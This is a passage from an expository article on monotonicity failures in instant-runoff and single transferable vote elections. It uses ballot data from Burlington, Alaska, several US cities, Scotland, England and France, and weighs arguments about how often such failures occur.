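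Burlington then repealed IRV. Miller reports that local activists had searched the ballots and found the changes that would make Kiss lose, and that the controversy led the city to adopt a two-round election. Miller points out that a two-round election has the same problem "but hides it better", since nobody records the voters' full rankings. The city has since gone back to ranked ballots, and *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) analyses its 2023 elections, among others.

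### Alaska, August 2022

In August 2022, Alaska used IRV in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. Peltola was a Democrat, and Palin and Begich were both Republicans. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, compiled these counts, which match the state's published totals and leave out write-in candidates:

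| First choice | Peltola second | Palin second | Begich second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | – | 4,645 | 47,407 | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 3,652 | – | 34,049 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | 15,467 | 27,053 | – | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich dropped out with 28.5% of the first preferences, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. As in Burlington, the eliminated candidate was the Condorcet winner. Begich led Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. (The authors' later survey of US elections prints a different result for Begich against Peltola, but the ballot counts in that survey don't support it.)

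If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead put Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have had 52,973 first preferences and been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. Any number of these voters from 5,164 to 8,407 would have had the same effect, and the lower figure is 2.7% of the electorate. Unlike in Burlington, voters who listed only the runner-up could have changed the winner this way without other voters also switching. Palin's supporters who ranked Begich second could not have done so by themselves. If 5,164 of them had put Peltola first, Palin would have been eliminated, but Peltola would have beaten Begich by 84,615 to 82,695.

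Fox and Bruyns imagine the same change in reverse. A week before the election, 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin might have planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second. Begich would have won on those ballots. If the 6,000 then abandoned Peltola and voted only for Palin, Peltola won because she lost their support. We cannot tell from the ballots whether this happened. Fox and Bruyns call that uncertainty "a clear weakness of IRV", though they have no evidence that such a shift occurred.

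The same three candidates ran again in November, with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes. But Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner, and Graham-Squire and McCune found no monotonicity failure. They also see the rematch as evidence about tactical voting. The August result gave voters better information than any poll, yet few of the two Republicans' supporters seem to have changed their votes in response.

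### Other American cases

Ballot records show that three more elections in the United States were vulnerable. Graham-Squire and McCune describe those in San Francisco and Minneapolis, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) covers the third.

| Election | Original winner | Change to the ballots | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco supervisor, District 7, 2020 | Melgar | 800 voters move Engardio from first to second, below Nguyen | Engardio |
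| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | 456 voters move Worlobah from second to first, above Arab | Gordon |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | 80 voters move Arab from first to second, below Gordon | Arab |
| Oakland school director, District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson | 2,000 voters move Hutchinson from second to first, above Resnick | Manigo |
| Oakland school director, District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson | 40 voters move Resnick from first to second, below Manigo | Resnick |

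The Minneapolis and Oakland elections both contained majority cycles, and both were vulnerable to upward and downward monotonicity failures. In Oakland, Hutchinson survived the first elimination by 37 votes, 8,227 to Manigo's 8,190. A downward failure would therefore have required just 38 of Resnick's supporters, about one in 700 of all voters, who could have made Resnick win by ranking Manigo first.

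The San Francisco failure depends on a much narrower range of vote changes. Nguyen was eliminated with 10,855 first preferences, 797 fewer than Melgar, so at least 798 of Engardio's supporters would have to put Nguyen first to eliminate Melgar instead. If more than 802 did so, Engardio would no longer beat Nguyen in the final round. The failure therefore occurs only if 798 to 802 people switch. In a survey that counts vulnerable elections, this one has the same weight as Alaska's, where thousands of different totals would produce a failure.

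A close three-way contest isn't always vulnerable to monotonicity failure. In Alaska's 2022 election for Senate District E, McCune and Wilson count 5,653 first preferences for Giessel, 5,535 for Holland and 5,521 for Cacy, a spread of 132 votes. Giessel won, and would have beaten Holland head-to-head by 7,883 to 5,953 and Cacy by 8,258 to 5,762. Neither kind of failure was possible because Giessel both led on first preferences and was the Condorcet winner.

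### Searching hundreds of elections

Individual cases don't tell us how common vulnerability is, because researchers write about the unusual elections. Graham-Squire and McCune looked for American single-winner elections in which nobody had a majority of first preferences, and collected ballots from as many as they could find, 182 in all, from 2004 to 2022. They ran programs that changed ballots in ways likely to alter the order of elimination, then checked whether the winner changed in the wrong direction.

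They found three elections vulnerable to upward failure (1.6%) and two vulnerable to downward failure (1.1%). The Minneapolis election was vulnerable to both, so four elections (2.2%) were vulnerable to at least one. The programs could have missed some cases, because nobody has a complete test for elections with many candidates and partial ballots. The Oakland election came too late for this sample. Adding it raises the rates to 2.2% for upward failure and 1.6% for downward failure, the figures the two researchers quote in their work on Scotland.

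The three upward failures occurred in the only three of the 182 elections where IRV did not elect a Condorcet winner. IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner in Burlington and Alaska, and Minneapolis had none. In the other 179 elections, IRV elected the Condorcet winner, who is safe from upward failure once only three candidates remain.

Cycles like the one in Minneapolis are very rare in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 ranked-choice elections from across the United States, and all but two have a Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson likewise report almost no cycles in actual elections, far fewer than under the impartial anonymous culture model. Actual elections are vulnerable less often than simulated ones because they have fewer cycles and because few of them are close three-way contests.

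The largest search for monotonicity failures covers Scotland, which has used the single transferable vote (STV) for local elections since 2007. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, obtained complete ballot records for 1,079 elections, mostly from 2012, 2017 and 2022. Only 30 of these filled a single seat. They searched the records with computer programs and checked every reported failure by hand.

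They found an anomaly of some type in 62 elections, but that total includes problems other than monotonicity failure as defined here. In nine elections, a losing candidate would have won a seat if fewer seats had been available. In 39, some voters would have done better by staying at home. The figures for raising and lowering candidates are smaller:

| Type of failure | Elections | Share of 1,079 |
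|---|---|---|
| Upward | 23 | 2.1% |
| Downward, strict definition | 9 | 0.8% |
| Downward, looser definition only | 8 | 0.7% |
| Upward or strict downward | 27 | 2.5% |

The looser definition covers voters who ranked only one candidate. If such a voter switches from X alone to Y alone, X falls, but Y also rises above every other unranked candidate, which the strict definition doesn't allow.

One of the 23 upward failures was in a single-seat election, the 2017 Perth City South by-election. With three candidates left, Leitch had 1,883 votes, Coates 1,762 and Barrett 1,733. IRV eliminated Barrett, and Coates beat Leitch by 2,381 to 2,227. If 151 people who voted only for Leitch had put Coates first and Leitch second, Leitch would have finished one vote behind Barrett. Barrett would then have beaten Coates by 2,353 to 2,009. As in Burlington and Alaska, IRV had eliminated the Condorcet winner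 in third place.

Elections for several seats can also violate monotonicity in other ways. In STV, a candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus votes pass to other candidates. In one Aberdeenshire ward in 2017, Morgan was the only candidate who did not win a seat. If 17 voters who ranked Morgan first and Davidson second had swapped them, Davidson would have reached the quota in the first round and received none of another winner's surplus, and Morgan would have won a seat. The same candidates would still have survived to the second-last round. The Scottish rate therefore includes a kind of failure that cannot occur in three-candidate IRV.

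Small changes can also matter a great deal in these counts. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) describes one in which replacing a single ballot changes the order of elimination and elects a candidate who had been losing by 14.19 votes. (Totals can be fractional because surplus votes pass on at reduced value.)

McCune and Graham-Squire also suggest that an upward failure harms the loser who would have won if the winner had received more support, since the winner keeps the seat. In a Highland ward in 2022, for example, Labour would have taken a seat from the Greens if some voters had ranked the Green candidate higher. Labour could in principle have gained the seat by campaigning for the Green candidate. In 15 of the 23 upward failures, some party would have won more seats in this way.

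### Estimates without full ballots

When full ballots are unavailable, researchers have to estimate some of the preferences, so their results depend partly on assumptions about the missing rankings. One example is Gallagher's study of Irish STV elections, which Graham-Squire and McCune classify as "semi-empirical". According to the review by McCune and Graham-Squire, estimates of the share of vulnerable elections range from zero to 1.5% in studies without complete ballots, other than the French one below.

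Miller shows how much those assumptions matter. He studied 2,642 constituency contests in England from the five British general elections between 1992 and 2010, nearly all of them between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. People had voted for one candidate under plurality, so Miller treated those votes as first preferences and used national surveys to estimate second preferences. He assumed that each party's supporters in a constituency split their second preferences in the same proportions as its supporters nationally that year.

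On this basis, 1.7% of the contests were vulnerable, 1.4% to upward failure and 0.3% to downward failure. But 60% of the contests had a majority winner, and all three candidates had at least a quarter of the vote in only 112 contests (4.2%). All 45 vulnerable contests were among these 112 competitive ones, so 40.2% of the competitive contests were vulnerable.

Miller then repeated the calculation with two other sets of second preferences:

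| Second preferences | Vulnerable, of all 2,642 | Vulnerable, of the 112 competitive |
|---|---|---|
| From national surveys | 1.7% | 40.2% |
| Liberal Democrats never last | 2.2% | 50.9% |
| Assigned at random | 0.6% | 13.4% |

Every row uses the same first preferences, so the almost fourfold variation in the rate comes entirely from the assumed second preferences. The survey-based row is the most credible, but it cannot account for local differences. Within the competitive group, the rate rises as contests get closer, from 28.6% where the last-placed candidate has about 25% of the vote to 81.8% where that candidate has 29–30%. The second figure comes from only 11 contests.

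French presidential elections are harder to test because voters choose one candidate in each round and never submit a ranking. Keskin and colleagues therefore tested a condition stronger than monotonicity, asking whether moving first-round votes to the eventual winner could change the winner's runoff opponent without giving the winner a majority.

If the first-round leader wins the election, shifting votes to the leader from the second-placed candidate can change the leader's final-round opponent exactly when the leader's distance from 50% is greater than the gap between second and third place. An election is certainly safe from monotonicity failure if neither this transfer nor any other in the winner's favor can change the winner's opponent. If one can, the election may still be safe, because the winner might beat the new opponent too.

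Of the ten elections from 1965 to 2017, only those of 1965 and 1974 passed. For the other eight, Keskin and colleagues used opinion polls and political studies to judge whether the new runoff would have elected a different president. They concluded that a monotonicity failure was plausible in 2002 and 2007. In 2002, Jacques Chirac led the first round, ahead of Jean-Marie Le Pen and Lionel Jospin. If Chirac had taken enough votes from Le Pen, he would have faced Jospin instead. In 2007, Nicolas Sarkozy could have faced François Bayrou if he had taken enough votes from Ségolène Royal.

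McCune and Graham-Squire overstate this result when they summarise it as a likely failure in 20% of French presidential elections. The figure comes from two of only ten elections, and in both cases the conclusion depends on a runoff that never took place.

### Are failures too rare to matter?

Defenders of IRV have long said that monotonicity failures hardly ever happen. Three claims have been especially influential. The first, drawn from Allard's 1996 calculation, is that a failure would occur in the United Kingdom once a century. Bradley, the chief electoral officer for Northern Ireland, wrote in 1995 that 22 years of STV there had revealed "no evidence" of the problem in practice. FairVote says there is no evidence that non-monotonicity has "ever played a role in any IRV election", including thousands of Australian federal contests.

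Scotland is a good comparison for Allard's claim, which also concerns STV elections in Britain. McCune and Graham-Squire put Allard's estimate at 0.028% of elections, which would mean about 0.3 expected failures in their sample of 1,079. They found 27 vulnerable elections. Even counting only strict downward failures, the one kind Allard is said to have considered, they found nine, about 30 times as many as the estimate implies.

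We would expect Bradley to have noticed no failures in twenty-two years whether vulnerable elections were rare or common. An official who supervises a count sees one set of ballots and one result, and as Miller notes, a failure becomes visible only if someone changes some of the ballots and counts again.

FairVote's claim is harder to refute because it is about elections in which a failure "played a role". No ballot record can establish that, even for Burlington or Alaska, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that no failure ever played a role. If the claim is that IRV elections are never vulnerable, the American cases disprove it.

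How rare the problem appears depends on which elections we count:

| Elections | Data | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections, 2004–2023 | Full ballots | At least 5 of 421 (1.2%) |
| US elections without a first-round majority, 2004–2022 | Full ballots | 4 of 182 (2.2%) |
| Scottish local elections, mostly for several seats | Full ballots | 27 of 1,079 (2.5%) |
| English constituency contests | Estimated second preferences | 45 of 2,642 (1.7%) |
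| English contests with all three candidates above a quarter | Estimated second preferences | 45 of 112 (40.2%) |

The first row uses the 421 elections that Fox and Bruyns collected to test versions of the Borda count. They did not search the elections for IRV failures, but the collection includes all five documented cases, so 1.2% is a minimum. In 228 of the elections, one candidate had a majority of first preferences, which makes a failure impossible. Excluding those elections raises the minimum to 2.6%.

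An earlier study by Graham-Squire and Zayatz shows even more clearly how the failure rate depends on which elections are counted. It covered elections in San Francisco and Alameda County from 2008 to 2016, along with Burlington's, and found one upward failure. McCune and Graham-Squire report this as one in 135 elections overall, one in 37 that went beyond the first round, and one in 13 competitive three-candidate contests.

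The overall rate, about 1%, is the most relevant figure for a city estimating how many of its future elections are likely to be vulnerable, provided that IRV doesn't change which candidates stand. The rate among elections without a majority is better for judging IRV itself, because IRV and plurality always elect the same candidate when someone wins a majority in the first round. The overall rate understates the risk in an election that polls already show to be a close three-way race. The English results suggest a risk of tens of per cent in such races, but we have too few full ballot records from them to give a reliable figure.

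Researchers who accept these numbers still disagree about their importance. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that failures are of little practical concern. They think it absurd to suppose that voters would try to engineer one, because the opportunity is rare and hard to recognise. But they add that a single failure could have serious consequences. Burlington gave up IRV after one election. Maine uses IRV to choose its presidential electors, so a failure there would matter far more than one in a city council race.

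Fox and Bruyns reply that this argument focuses on the wrong source of danger. Votes change during every campaign because of debates, endorsements, advertisements and scandals, and any of these could move 6,000 people from Palin to Peltola without anyone intending a paradox. This is a better account of how a failure would arise, but it doesn't make failures more common, because the right voters must still change their votes, in the right numbers, in one of the few vulnerable elections.

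Morton, who defends IRV from long experience of Australian elections, argues that the criteria theorists use to judge voting methods may need reconsidering. Theorists prefer other methods because IRV violates more of these criteria, but Morton says that none of those alternatives is used in real elections. That overstates the case, since Fox and Bruyns point out that Nauru elects its parliament with a version of the Borda count and Slovenia uses the Borda count for two minority seats. A method's continued use is also weak evidence about a defect that voters can't see.

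More ballots are becoming available. FairVote's *Ranked choice voting in 2025* counts 18 American cities and counties that held ranked-choice elections that year, three of them for the first time. The surveys above end in 2022 or 2023, so they include none of these elections. Only five American cases have been documented so far, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimated rate.
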